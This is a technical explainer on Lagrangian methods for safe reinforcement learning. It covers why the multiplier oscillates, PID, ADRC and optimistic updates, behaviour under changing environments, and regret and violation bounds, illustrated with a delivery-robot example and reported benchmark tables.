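A Lagrangian method oscillates because the multiplier λ adds up past violations. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even when the cost is already falling, so it peaks just as the agent gets back to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the cost climbs over the limit again. The usual remedy is to make λ respond to the present violation as well, which damps the oscillation.

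### A spring without friction

Suppose the delivery robot on the dry floor changes its probability p of driving fast a little at a time. If it follows the slope of the Lagrangian with learning rate η, then

p′ = η(3 − 0.2λ),

where the prime marks the change per round of training. The price changes at the rate

λ′ = K_I(0.2p − 0.05) = 0.2K_I(p − 0.25).

Differentiating the equation for p gives p″ = −0.2ηλ′, and substituting λ′ gives

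p″ + 0.04ηK_I(p − 0.25) = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around 0.25 forever, completing a cycle every 31.4/√(ηK_I) rounds. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). If the multiplier starts some distance from 15, the amplitude of the oscillation in p is that distance times √(η/K_I), so making K_I 100 times larger makes the oscillations ten times smaller and ten times faster.

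John Platt and Alan Barr derived the general version in 1988, for a system that minimises f(x) while keeping g(x) = 0. As *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* recounts, the two updates combine into

x″ + A x′ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where α is the learning rate of the multiplier. The matrix A provides the friction, and it comes entirely from the curvature of f and g. Platt and Barr showed that the system settles at a point that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, though it may oscillate on the way.

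The robot's reward and cost are linear in p, so A is zero. The same is true of any CMDP written in terms of visit frequencies. The linearity that removes the duality gap therefore also removes the damping. Reward and cost do curve as functions of a neural network's parameters, but that curvature isn't guaranteed to damp the oscillation.

In the table, the robot starts at p = 0.35 and λ = 15, with η = 0.5 and K_I = 50. In each round it measures its average number of bumps, updates the multiplier λ, and then takes one step on p. The last two columns show the results with a proportional term, K_P(0.2p − 0.05) with K_P = 25, added to the multiplier.

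| Round | p, K_P = 0 | λ, K_P = 0 | p, K_P = 25 | λ, K_P = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 16 | 0.350 | 16.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.200 | 15.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.175 | 14.38 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 14 | 0.238 | 14.56 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 14 | 0.281 | 15.09 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 15 | 0.272 | 15.27 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 16 | 0.245 | 15.09 |

Without the proportional term, the robot has exactly the right p in round 1. But the price is still 16, so the robot goes on slowing down, and after six rounds it is back where it started. (If both updates used the previous round's values, the swings would grow by 41% per round.) With the proportional term, the price drops as soon as p does, and the swings die away. The equation becomes

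p″ + 0.04ηK_P p′ + 0.04ηK_I(p − 0.25) = 0,

and the middle term is the missing friction. More of it is not always better. In this equation K_P = 100 would stop the swinging altogether, but with steps as coarse as those in the table, any K_P above 75 makes the swings grow.

### Three terms in the price

Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel, who wrote the paper on PID Lagrangian methods, borrowed this remedy from control engineering, where proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers are standard. After each round they set the price to

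λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess cost. The term I is the running total of Δ, floored at zero, and ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary Lagrangian update.

The integral term K_I I is still necessary because it keeps the multiplier up once the excess is gone. With a proportional term alone, the multiplier could stay at 15 only if the robot permanently exceeded the limit. At K_P = 500, for instance, the robot would settle at 0.08 bumps per trip, which is 0.03 over the limit, because 500 × 0.03 = 15.

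The derivative term K_D ∂ can act before any violation. If the robot's average rises from 0.02 to 0.04 bumps per trip, it is still under the limit of 0.05, but with K_D = 50 the term raises the multiplier λ by 1. The term responds only to rising costs, so it never slows a return to safety. Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. Because cost estimates are noisy, they smooth the proportional and derivative signals and measure the rise in cost over 15 iterations. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise make policy steps destructively large.

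An older way to damp the oscillation is to subtract a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(J_C − d)², from the agent's objective. In the robot example, this has the same effect as a proportional term with K_P = c. In general, the penalty also adds a curvature term to the damping matrix that can reduce the damping. The PID update avoids this term and leaves the agent's objective unchanged.

### What the terms did in Safety Gym

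Stooke and colleagues tested the ordinary Lagrangian update in Safety Gym, where robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards, which often lie in the way. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. In most environments, the cost either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. In one Doggo run, the cost and the Lagrange multiplier showed the same 90-degree phase shift as a frictionless spring. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillation in a hard Doggo task at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

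When the researchers raised K_I without a proportional term, the oscillations became faster and smaller, as the spring equation predicts, and eventually disappeared, but the return also fell. At K_I = 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes from one iteration to the next, so the agent kept switching between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. Noise probably caused the jumps, since an error in the measured cost moves the multiplier by K_I times the error. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn from the reward at every iteration.

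They also plotted the final return against the total violation during training, without letting safe iterations cancel unsafe ones. PI control, which uses the proportional and integral terms, reached combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any K_I they tried. It reduced violations in all four environments in this comparison when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a Doggo task. In other tests, when the researchers raised the limit partway through training, the derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit.

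The right values for the three gains depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, the robot's correct Lagrange multiplier would be 150, and K_P, K_I and K_D would have to grow tenfold to produce the same behaviour. To remove this dependence, the paper multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. Training on a simple navigation task then went almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

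### How much the tuning matters

Five years later, Spoor and colleagues compared one PI setting with the ordinary update on four navigation tasks and found the advantage of PI control less reliable. The table gives the best return within the limit and the share of time steps in violation after the agent first reached the limit.

| Task | Return, ordinary | Violations, ordinary | Return, PI | Violations, PI |
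|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PI control made the Lagrange multiplier steadier but did not always reduce constraint violations. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains and is not plug-and-play.

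This seems right as practical advice, but it is weak evidence against the proportional term. The ordinary update used K_I = 0.035, whereas the PI controller used 0.0001 for both gains, so the comparison added a proportional term and also made the integral term 350 times slower. The slower integral term alone could explain why the agent in the Goal task never reached the limit. The Safety Gym experiments used K_P = 0.25 or 1, and the gap is very large even if the two studies scale costs differently. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one configuration and did not correct for reward scale.

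Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, report that their agent still oscillated under PID control. They attribute this to the integral term, a running total that grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. They replace it with a weighted average of past excesses, which stops the build-up. However, the average fades once the excess is gone, so it cannot hold the robot's multiplier at 15 without a permanent violation. Their agent had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with on two Safety Gym tasks, but it also explored more cautiously and estimated costs differently, so the result is only weak evidence that the weighted average helped.

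### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce the tuning with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering. ADRC treats everything that changes the cost apart from the Lagrange multiplier, such as policy changes, noise and shifts in the environment, as a single disturbance f. An observer estimates f from recent values of the cost and the multiplier, and the controller sets the multiplier to cancel f.

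Let x be the cost per episode. With signs chosen so that a higher price pushes the cost down, the model is

x″ = f − λ.

(The paper prints a plus sign in front of λ, but its final update rule fits the minus sign.) The observer corrects its estimate of f at a speed ω. The controller also doesn't aim straight at the limit d. It follows a target r that starts at the current cost and slides smoothly down to d. Combining the observer and the controller gives

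λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(x − r) + (k_d + ω)(x′ − r′) + ωk_p ∫(x − r) dt − r″,

where k_p and k_d are the controller's own gains.

If r stays at d, this is a PID update with K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_D = k_d + ω and K_I = ωk_p, so the method contains PID as a special case. For a fixed target and a fixed ω, the observer amounts to a way of choosing PID gains. The method goes beyond PID by using a moving target and adjusting ω during training.

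The moving target allows early violations by design. If the cost starts at 60 with a limit of 25 and the target r moves at speed c = 0.1 per round, then r is about 51 after 10 rounds, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. Zhang and colleagues argue that aiming at 25 from the start would cause abrupt changes in the Lagrange multiplier and repeated overshoot. But a schedule that permits violations is an odd choice when the limit must hold during training.

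The observer provably estimates the disturbance more accurately than an integral term does when ω exceeds a minimum that depends on how strongly the disturbance reacts to the cost and to the cost's rate of change. If ω also meets a further condition, the observer responds with less delay too. The proof applies to the simplified model, not to a neural network in training. In practice, the algorithm estimates the two sensitivities from differences between successive costs, so noise can distort the estimates.

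The experiments combined each type of Lagrange multiplier update with PPO, the closely related TRPO, and DDPG and TD3, which also learn from older data. The table shows the violation rate (%) during training on two simulated driving tasks.

| Algorithm | Car Push: ordinary | Car Push: PID | Car Push: ADRC | Racecar Goal: ordinary | Racecar Goal: PID | Racecar Goal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
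| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every case, though its lead with DDPG and TD3 on Racecar Goal was small, and the PPO results there varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The abstract's "up to 74%" reduction in violations is a best case. ADRC's violation rates in the table still range from 29% to 71%.

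In a PPO test on Racecar Goal, the violation rate was 79% with PID and 33% with full ADRC. Removing ADRC's moving target raised the rate to 65%, and removing its adjustment of ω raised it to 54%, so both parts helped. ADRC also depends on tuning. In the same environment, its violation rate rose from 20% at k_p = 0.01 to 70% at k_p = 1, although even the worst of these settings had a lower rate than PID.

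The benefit also lasted beyond training, at least in a swimming task. With PPO, the final violation rate was 14% under ADRC and 28% under PID, at nearly the same reward. With TRPO, it was 12% under ADRC and 38% under PID, and the reward was higher under ADRC.

### Slowing the policy when the price is high

All these methods improve how the Lagrange multiplier is adjusted, but the policy also has a learning rate. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) points out that the best policy learning rate depends on the multiplier. In a simulated car task, a rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was fixed at 1, but 0.0003 worked better when it was fixed at 5.

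The explanation is that the penalised objective contains λ times the cost, so its slope can change more sharply when λ is large. If L_R and L_C bound how fast the slopes of reward and cost can change, the bound for the whole objective is L(λ) = L_R + λL_C. The step size that minimises the paper's error bound is 1/(2L(λ)), and a second bound gives a step size proportional to 1/L(λ)². These constants are expensive to estimate, so the practical algorithm uses

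η = H₁/(λ + H₂) or η = H₁/(λ + H₂)²,

with H₁ and H₂ chosen by hand. With H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3 in the first formula, the rate falls from 0.00025 at λ = 1 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. The price itself follows a PID update.

In the robot's equation, lowering η slows the swings and weakens the proportional term's effect, because both terms contain η. It adds no friction, so any gain has to come from more stable policy steps. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adaptive rates beat every constant rate tested on two tasks in which a ball or a car moves in circles, and roughly matched the best constant rate on two running tasks.

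The adaptive rates were also less sensitive to a poor choice of settings. Across eight scalings of H₁ or of the constant rate on the car-running task, the two adaptive formulas had average returns of 529 and 531, compared with 514 for the constant rate. Their average costs were also higher, at 11.0 and 9.9 compared with 9.0, and the first exceeded the limit of 10.

The theory assumes that the penalised objective is strongly concave, which Chen and colleagues concede is generally false in reinforcement learning. It is also false for the robot, whose objective is linear in p.

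### Converging on average

Over the six-round cycle in the robot's table, p and λ average exactly 0.25 and 15. This would count as a success under a theorem about averages, although the robot's behavior never converges and it exceeds the limit in two of the six rounds.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of convergence. In average-iterate convergence, the average of all policies and Lagrange multipliers so far approaches the solution, where averaging policies means averaging their visit frequencies. In last-iterate convergence, the current policy and multiplier approach the solution. The standard guarantees for Lagrangian training cover only average-iterate convergence.

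Averaging learning curves over several runs can also hide oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a threshold. The averaged curves looked stable, but in a single run the agent kept switching between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Adding curvature can make the last iterate converge. Suppose the robot also receives a small penalty, (μ/2)(p − p₀)², for moving away from an earlier policy p₀, much like the KL penalty for language models. This adds a friction term, ημp′, to its equation. The robot still settles at p = 0.25, because the Lagrange multiplier only stops changing when the cost equals the limit. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods* cites a method by Dongsheng Ding and colleagues (2024) that regularises the Lagrangian and has a last-iterate convergence guarantee.

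The penalty also shows why convergence proofs require the Lagrange multiplier to change slowly relative to the policy. With μ = 1 and η = 0.5, the robot approaches 0.25 without oscillating as long as K_I is at most about 3.1. An initial error shrinks to roughly a third in about five rounds at K_I = 3, compared with about 80 rounds at K_I = 0.3.

Stooke and colleagues point out that when the Lagrange multiplier is updated slowly, the agent may go through many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. They hope a control-theoretic analysis could relax the requirement for slow updates, but leave that for future work.

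### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD gets last-iterate convergence without slowing the Lagrange multiplier's updates. It uses optimistic gradients, which replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the gradient's most recent change by one step.

The effect appears in a simple game where one player picks a number x to make the product xy small, and the other picks a number y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. Each ordinary gradient step is at right angles to the line towards the solution, so the players circle it and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.3, their distance from it grows by 4.4% per step. With the optimistic correction, the distance eventually shrinks by about 5% per step.

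For the price, the optimistic rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(2Δ − Δ_prev)),

where Δ_prev is the excess in the previous round. Apart from the floor at zero, adding up these changes gives K_I times the running total of Δ plus K_I times the latest Δ. That is a PI controller with K_P = K_I.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not enough to stop the oscillation in general, although making only the multiplier optimistic would let the agent use any standard algorithm. In the game with payoff xy, for example, an optimistic player and an ordinary one circle endlessly.

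This is consistent with the damping in Safety Gym, where the experiments set K_P to 0.25 or 1 and K_I mostly far lower. When the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously from old values, ordinary steps drift outwards, and a proportional term with K_P = K_I only roughly cancels the drift. On the robot's problem, a larger K_P does damp the cycle when steps are small.

Optimism is harder to implement for the policy because the agent learns from small samples of experience, and the previous gradient came from different states and actions than the current one. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network, evaluates both networks on the same sample and uses twice the new estimate minus the old one. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. Without this limit, ReLOAD failed to converge even on a problem with two states.

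In one experiment, the agent had to catch falling balls while spending only a little time on the left side of the screen. The ordinary Lagrangian agent oscillated between two bad policies. In one it caught the balls but stayed too long on the left, and in the other it kept to the limit but ignored every ball that fell there. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then crossed over to make the catch. The height-limited walker learned to move forward on its knees.

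ReLOAD scored higher than PID control and agents with a fixed multiplier on five simulated control tasks chosen because they make ordinary Lagrangian agents oscillate. The score was the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so it does not measure safety alone. The fixed multiplier was the average of the final multipliers from ordinary runs. The weaker results of the fixed-multiplier agents are consistent with the robot example, where many policies are equally good at the correct multiplier, λ = 15. ReLOAD's theory covers this case because it guarantees that the policy and multiplier converge together.

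That guarantee holds when the agent optimises visit frequencies directly, which is a convex problem. Moskovitz and colleagues say they have no theory for the non-convex version with neural networks. They also found that the limits in Calian and colleagues' benchmark were too extreme to cause oscillation, so an algorithm can do well on those tasks without having solved the problem.

### Counting violations without cancelling them

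Suppose each round in the robot's table consists of 100 trips. Without the proportional term, the robot is on average two bumps over the limit in each of two rounds per cycle and two under it in each of two others. After 100 cycles the signed total violation is zero, but the positive violation, which counts only the excesses, is 400 bumps. With K_P = 25, the positive violation levels off at about 3.3 bumps.

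An average-iterate guarantee bounds only the signed sum of violations, so iterations below the cost limit can cancel out iterations above it. Chen and colleagues, for example, prove that the cost averaged over all training iterations ends up at or below the limit, and the endless cycle satisfies that. Müller and colleagues (2024) instead use the positive violation, which counts only the amount by which each iteration exceeds the limit.

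Last-iterate convergence helps with this count. If the current policy approaches one that stays within the limit, the excess per round goes to zero, and so does the average positive violation. The total may still grow without bound if convergence is slow. For instance, an excess of 2/√k bumps in round k adds up to about 400 bumps after 10,000 rounds.

None of the controllers is certain to prevent the first violation. The proportional and integral terms raise the multiplier only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The derivative term can act earlier, but only after the measured cost rises. If a robot must never hit anyone, any cost above zero means that it has already hit someone.

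## What happens to Lagrangian methods when the environment changes?

When the environment changes, the right penalty for harm usually changes too, and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets that penalty, takes time to adjust. Until it does, the agent exceeds the safety limit or gives up reward. For the usual integral update, simple arithmetic gives the net constraint violation over one such adjustment. Several theorems bound the total over many adjustments, but only if the environment doesn't change too much.

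### The cost of a thaw

Suppose the delivery robot has worked on ice long enough to settle at p = 0.1 and λ = 6, and then the floor dries. A fast trip now causes 0.2 bumps instead of 0.5, so the robot gains more reward per bump, and the correct penalty λ rises to 15. While λ is still 6, the robot's best response is to drive fast on every trip. This causes 0.2 bumps per trip, four times the limit, even though the floor has become safer.

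If the robot updates λ after every trip with K_I = 0.1, each of these trips raises λ by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 on average. λ therefore takes 600 trips to rise from 6 to 15, and over those trips the robot causes 90 more bumps than the limit allows.

A robot that changes its policy more gradually ends up with the same total. Every update adds K_I times the current excess to λ, so over the whole transition

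λ_end − λ_start = K_I Σ (J_C − d).

The net excess is therefore (15 − 6)/K_I = 9/K_I. When K_I = 0.1, this is 90 bumps with one trip per update and 9,000 bumps with 100 trips per update.

Proportional and derivative terms damp the oscillation but don't change this sum. Once the robot has settled, its cost is at the limit and no longer rising, so both terms are zero and λ equals the integral term. That term is 6 before the thaw and 15 afterwards, and only accumulated excess can raise it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* uses the same fact to show that the extra terms don't change the solution.

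The proportional and derivative terms affect when violations happen. With K_P = 180 and small enough policy steps, an excess of 0.05 raises the multiplier to 15, because 6 + 180 × 0.05 = 15. The robot then starts at about twice the limit instead of four times. But the integral term now grows more slowly, and the excess takes 1,800 trips to fall to 37% of its initial value, so the total excess is still 0.05 × 1,800 = 90. Damping can also prevent overshoot, and so avoid violations that later safe trips would cancel in the net sum. The total positive violation is never smaller than the net excess, however, so no choice of K_P and K_D brings it below 90.

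The calculation assumes that the limit stays constant, that the robot settles before and after the thaw, and that neither λ nor the running total in the integral term is clipped at zero. Clipping discards credit for safe trips, so the net excess could be less than 9/K_I.

A higher K_I reduces the excess, but setting it too high would make the robot react mostly to luck. At K_I = 10, the formula gives an excess of only 0.9 bumps. However, a single trip either has a bump or doesn't, and one bump would raise λ by 9.5, more than the full increase from 6 to 15.

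When the floor freezes again, the correct Lagrange multiplier falls back to 6 and the net excess is −90. The robot drives slowly for 1,800 trips and loses 0.3 reward on each. If its policy changes gradually, it also exceeds the limit on the first few trips. Over a full cycle of thaw and freeze, the net excess is zero, but the positive violation is at least 90 bumps.

### Measuring change

Proofs about a changing environment need a benchmark for the reward and a measure of the change. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each episode. In the robot example, that policy earns 1.75 on a dry floor and 1.3 on ice. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret cannot be achieved without further assumptions, so theorems usually assume a variation budget, which limits the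 total change in the environment.

The conference version of Ding and Lavaei's paper, *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2023), uses two budgets. B_Δ covers changes in the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, and a thaw uses 0.3 of it, just as a freeze does. B_* adds up the changes in the best policy. A thaw uses 0.3 of that too, since the probabilities of driving fast and slowly each change by 0.15. If both speeds earned an extra 0.5 from tomorrow, B_Δ would grow but B_* would not, because the best policy would stay the same. Ding and Lavaei assume that the agent knows both budgets, or upper bounds on them.

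### Restarts and optimism

Old data is a problem for any agent that learns from averages. After 900 fast trips on ice and 100 on a dry floor, the robot's average is 0.47 bumps per fast trip, but the current rate is 0.2. Restarts fix this by discarding the old estimates every W episodes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies restarts in problems without constraints.

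The choice of W is a compromise. The error from noise shrinks like 1/√W, so short periods are noisy. The error from drift grows with W. If the environment changes by B in total over T episodes, it changes by about WB/T within one period. The two errors are equal at

W = (T/B)^(2/3).

Each error is then about (B/T)^(1/3) per episode, or T^(2/3) B^(1/3) over the whole run. For T = 27,000 and B = 1, the method restarts every 900 episodes and has a total error of about 900, ignoring constant factors. If the environment changed eight times as much (B = 8), the total error would only double.

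Ding and Lavaei combine restarts with an optimistic Lagrangian update. They write the constraint as a minimum safety score. Restated in terms of cost, each episode goes as follows.

1. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by exp(α(Q_R − λQ_C)), where Q_R and Q_C estimate the reward and cost still to come, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Every L episodes, it first resets the policy to equal probabilities.
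2. The agent runs the policy for one episode.
3. The price changes by K_I(Ĵ_C − d − ξλ), where Ĵ_C is the estimated cost. The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a cap χ.
4. The algorithm re-estimates Q_R and Q_C from the data since the last restart, with a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried.

The bonus raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate, so the agent treats an unfamiliar action as both more rewarding and safer than the data suggest. This optimism makes the agent explore, and the proof depends on it. But it is a drawback in a safety method, because the agent finds out that an action is harmful by taking it.

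The restarts don't change λ, which seems right, because resetting it to zero after the thaw would raise the net excess from 90 bumps to 15/K_I, or 150.

### Two conditions on the constraints

A changing constraint could make the Lagrange multiplier λ very large. Ding and Lavaei give two conditions, either of which is enough for them to control λ.

One assumption is uniform slack, which means that Slater's condition must hold in every episode with a margin of at least γ, and the agent must know γ. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and each episode has H steps, the optimal λ is then at most H/γ, so the algorithm caps λ at 2H/γ and sets ξ to zero. The robot satisfies this assumption with γ = 0.05 because slow driving causes no bumps on either floor.

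The alternative doesn't require slack, so it can also cover a total ban on harm, which never leaves any. Some policy must still meet the limit in every episode, and the agent must know how much the costs and transition probabilities change within each restart period. Ding and Lavaei suggest it for power grids, where demand forecasts are usually available, and for tasks where only the rewards change, such as a maze with a moving target.

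Without slack, λ has no cap, and the term ξλ restrains its growth instead. But λ can then stay at 15 only if the cost remains above the limit by 15ξ. At ξ = 0.001, the robot would permanently cause 0.015 more bumps per trip than the limit allows. The theorem uses a smaller ξ for longer runs, so this excess approaches zero only as the run length goes to infinity.

With a small number of states and uniform slack, regret and net violation are both at most of the order of

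T^(2/3) (B_Δ + B_*)^(1/3) / γ.

The exponents are the same as in the restart argument. Under the alternative condition, the designer can trade reward against safety. At one extreme, regret grows like T^(2/3) and violation like T^(5/6), and at the other both grow like T^(3/4). When the state space is large and rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, regret and violation both grow like T^(3/4) under either condition.

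These bounds are only useful if the budgets grow more slowly than T. Suppose the floor freezes or thaws once every 1,000 trips. Both budgets then grow in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Even with all the hidden constants set to 1, the bound for the robot is about two bumps per trip, while driving fast on ice every time would cause only 0.5 bumps per trip. So the theory covers environments whose changes become rarer or smaller, but is of little use for one with regular seasons.

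### Doing without a model and without a known budget

Ding and Lavaei's method estimates the transition probabilities. Non-stationary Triple-Q, the algorithm in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), does not, which saves memory and computation. It keeps running estimates of Q_R and Q_C and a "virtual queue" Z that takes the place of λ. It divides the run into frames of T^0.6/B^(2/3) episodes, about 4,000 for a million episodes and B = 1. Z stays fixed within a frame. At the end of each frame, the algorithm changes Z by the estimated average excess plus a small safety margin ε, and resets Q_R and Q_C to optimistic values.

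Regret grows like T^(4/5) B^(1/3), where T is the number of episodes. The algorithm for fixed environments in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) has the same exponent on T. That algorithm already worked in frames, so the restarts do not increase the exponent.

Wei and colleagues also prove "zero constraint violation", using the same sum as the thaw. The net excess is at most the frame length times the final value of Z, plus estimation errors, minus εT for the safety margin. For large T the margin outweighs the other terms, so the expected net excess is zero or less, though individual episodes can still exceed the limit. For the robot, with two actions, slack of 0.05 and B = 1, the theorem requires more than 10^44 trips, which is too many for the guarantee to be usable. The proof is surely pessimistic, since Wei and colleagues report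 that their algorithm quickly met its constraint in a simulated grid world.

The theorem for small state spaces also assumes that change is spread fairly evenly over the frames. This assumption suits a floor that ices over slowly, but not one that thaws suddenly. The version for linear function approximation drops the assumption and has regret of order T^(3/4).

When B is unknown, the algorithm has to guess it. Wei and colleagues divide the run into epochs of T^(5/9) episodes and start a fresh copy of the algorithm in each epoch, using one guess from a short list. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, picks the guess. It rates each guess by the reward plus a small credit based on the guess's safety score, but a guess that breaks the constraint gets only the credit. Withholding the reward keeps the bandit from favouring guesses that break the constraint, and the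 credit lets it distinguish small violations from large ones. Regret then grows like T^(8/9).

### Change as corruption

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) measures change by adding up each episode's distance from a single fixed environment, chosen to make the total as small as possible. This total is called the corruption, C. Suppose the floor is dry for 5,000 trips and icy for the next 5,000. The variation is 0.3, because the floor changes once, but the corruption is 5,000 × 0.3 = 1,500. If the floor instead freezes for 100 trips and then thaws, the variation is 0.6, because it changes twice, and the corruption is 100 × 0.3 = 30. Corruption therefore suits short disturbances better than lasting shifts.

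When the agent knows C, the method widens its error margins for rewards and costs to allow for the corruption. In each episode it then solves a linear program using the highest plausible rewards and the lowest plausible costs. Safe policies remain available with high probability, and the method excludes unsafe ones as the margins narrow. Regret and positive violation are both at most of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors.

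When C is unknown, a master algorithm runs about log₂T copies of the method (14 for 10,000 episodes), with C set to 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each episode the master picks one copy at random, with weights that depend on past results, and only that copy receives the new data. The master scores each copy by the reward it missed plus a fixed multiple of its estimated positive violation. The bounds stay at √T + C up to logarithmic factors, but the master needs a lower bound on the slack as an input.

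Charging only for the excess has a useful side effect. With such a penalty the robot maximises

1 + 3p − λ max(0, J_C − d).

Below the limit, driving faster incurs no penalty. Above it, at any λ over 15, the penalty for extra bumps exceeds the reward gained on either floor. The best choice is exactly p = 0.25 on a dry floor and p = 0.1 on ice, so a fixed λ such as 20 works on both. No other choice ties with the best one, and λ does not have to climb after a thaw. Stradi and colleagues prove that a high enough fixed λ always works if there is slack. The agent still has to learn the new bump rate when the floor changes, because the penalty depends on the expected cost rather than the bumps of a single trip.

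Their regret is static, meaning that it compares the learner with a single fixed policy. If the floor is dry half the time and icy the other half, and the benchmark policy can't tell which, it drives fast with probability 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14. It then causes about 0.07 bumps per trip on ice, so it meets the limit of 0.05 only on average over both floors. The table compares the bounds for small state spaces, showing only their dependence on T and C.

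| Method | Amount of change known? | Benchmark | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, with slack | Yes | Best policy for each episode | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3), net |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | Best policy for each episode | T^(4/5) | Zero, net, for very large T |
| Wei and colleagues, with guessing | No | Best policy for each episode | T^(8/9) | Zero, net, for very large T |
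| Stradi and colleagues | Yes or no | Best fixed policy | √T + C | √T + C, positive |

### What no algorithm can do

If the environment changes all the time, C grows in proportion to T and the last row guarantees nothing. No algorithm can fix this in general. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove this with a game with two actions and two kinds of day. The bold action always earns a reward of 1, and its cost is −1 on good days and 1 on bad days. The cautious action always has a cost of −1, and its reward is 0 on good days and −1 on bad days. The average cost must not exceed zero.

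Someone who knew in advance that at most half the days would be bad could choose the bold action every day. The costs would cancel, and the average reward would be 1. But the agent doesn't know the future, and an opponent chooses which days are bad as follows.

1. The opponent plays bad days until the agent has chosen the bold action on no more than three quarters of all days so far.
2. It then plays good days until exactly half of all days have been bad, and returns to step 1.

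If the agent stays too bold, step 1 never ends and the average cost stays at 0.5 or more, so the agent breaks the constraint. If it becomes more cautious, the good days begin, and at the end of step 2 the hindsight benchmark is 1. But by then the agent has chosen the bold action on at most 7/8 of all days, so its average reward is at most 7/8. This gap of at least 1/8 recurs at the end of every cycle.

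So no algorithm can guarantee, for every possible sequence, both that its average cost meets the limit in the long run and that its average reward catches up with that of the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average over the same sequence. In this game, an algorithm can guarantee safety alone by always taking the cautious action, which meets the limit every day.

The result also depends on both the agent and the opponent influencing the cost. Mannor and colleagues show that the agent can reach the hindsight benchmark if its own actions alone determine the cost, or if the opponent alone determines the cost and the constraint can always be met. A robot whose rewards change while its bump rates stay fixed is an example of the first case.

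Mannor and colleagues prove that an agent can always reach a lower benchmark, the highest convex curve that never rises above the graph of hindsight reward against the share of bad days. They also prove that with a single constraint, no higher continuous curve is reachable. In the game, this benchmark is a straight line from 1, when every day is good, to 0, when every day is bad. With half the days bad, the best reward an agent can guarantee is therefore 0.5 instead of 1.

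*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) also accepts less reward, in this case for CMDPs whose constraints change arbitrarily. Its method keeps net violation sublinear and earns, in the long run, at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward without constraints, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit in its worst situation. This reward guarantee is very weak when ρ is small. The robot has ρ = 0.05, so it is guaranteed about 5% of 4, or 0.19 per trip, while driving slowly every time would earn 1.

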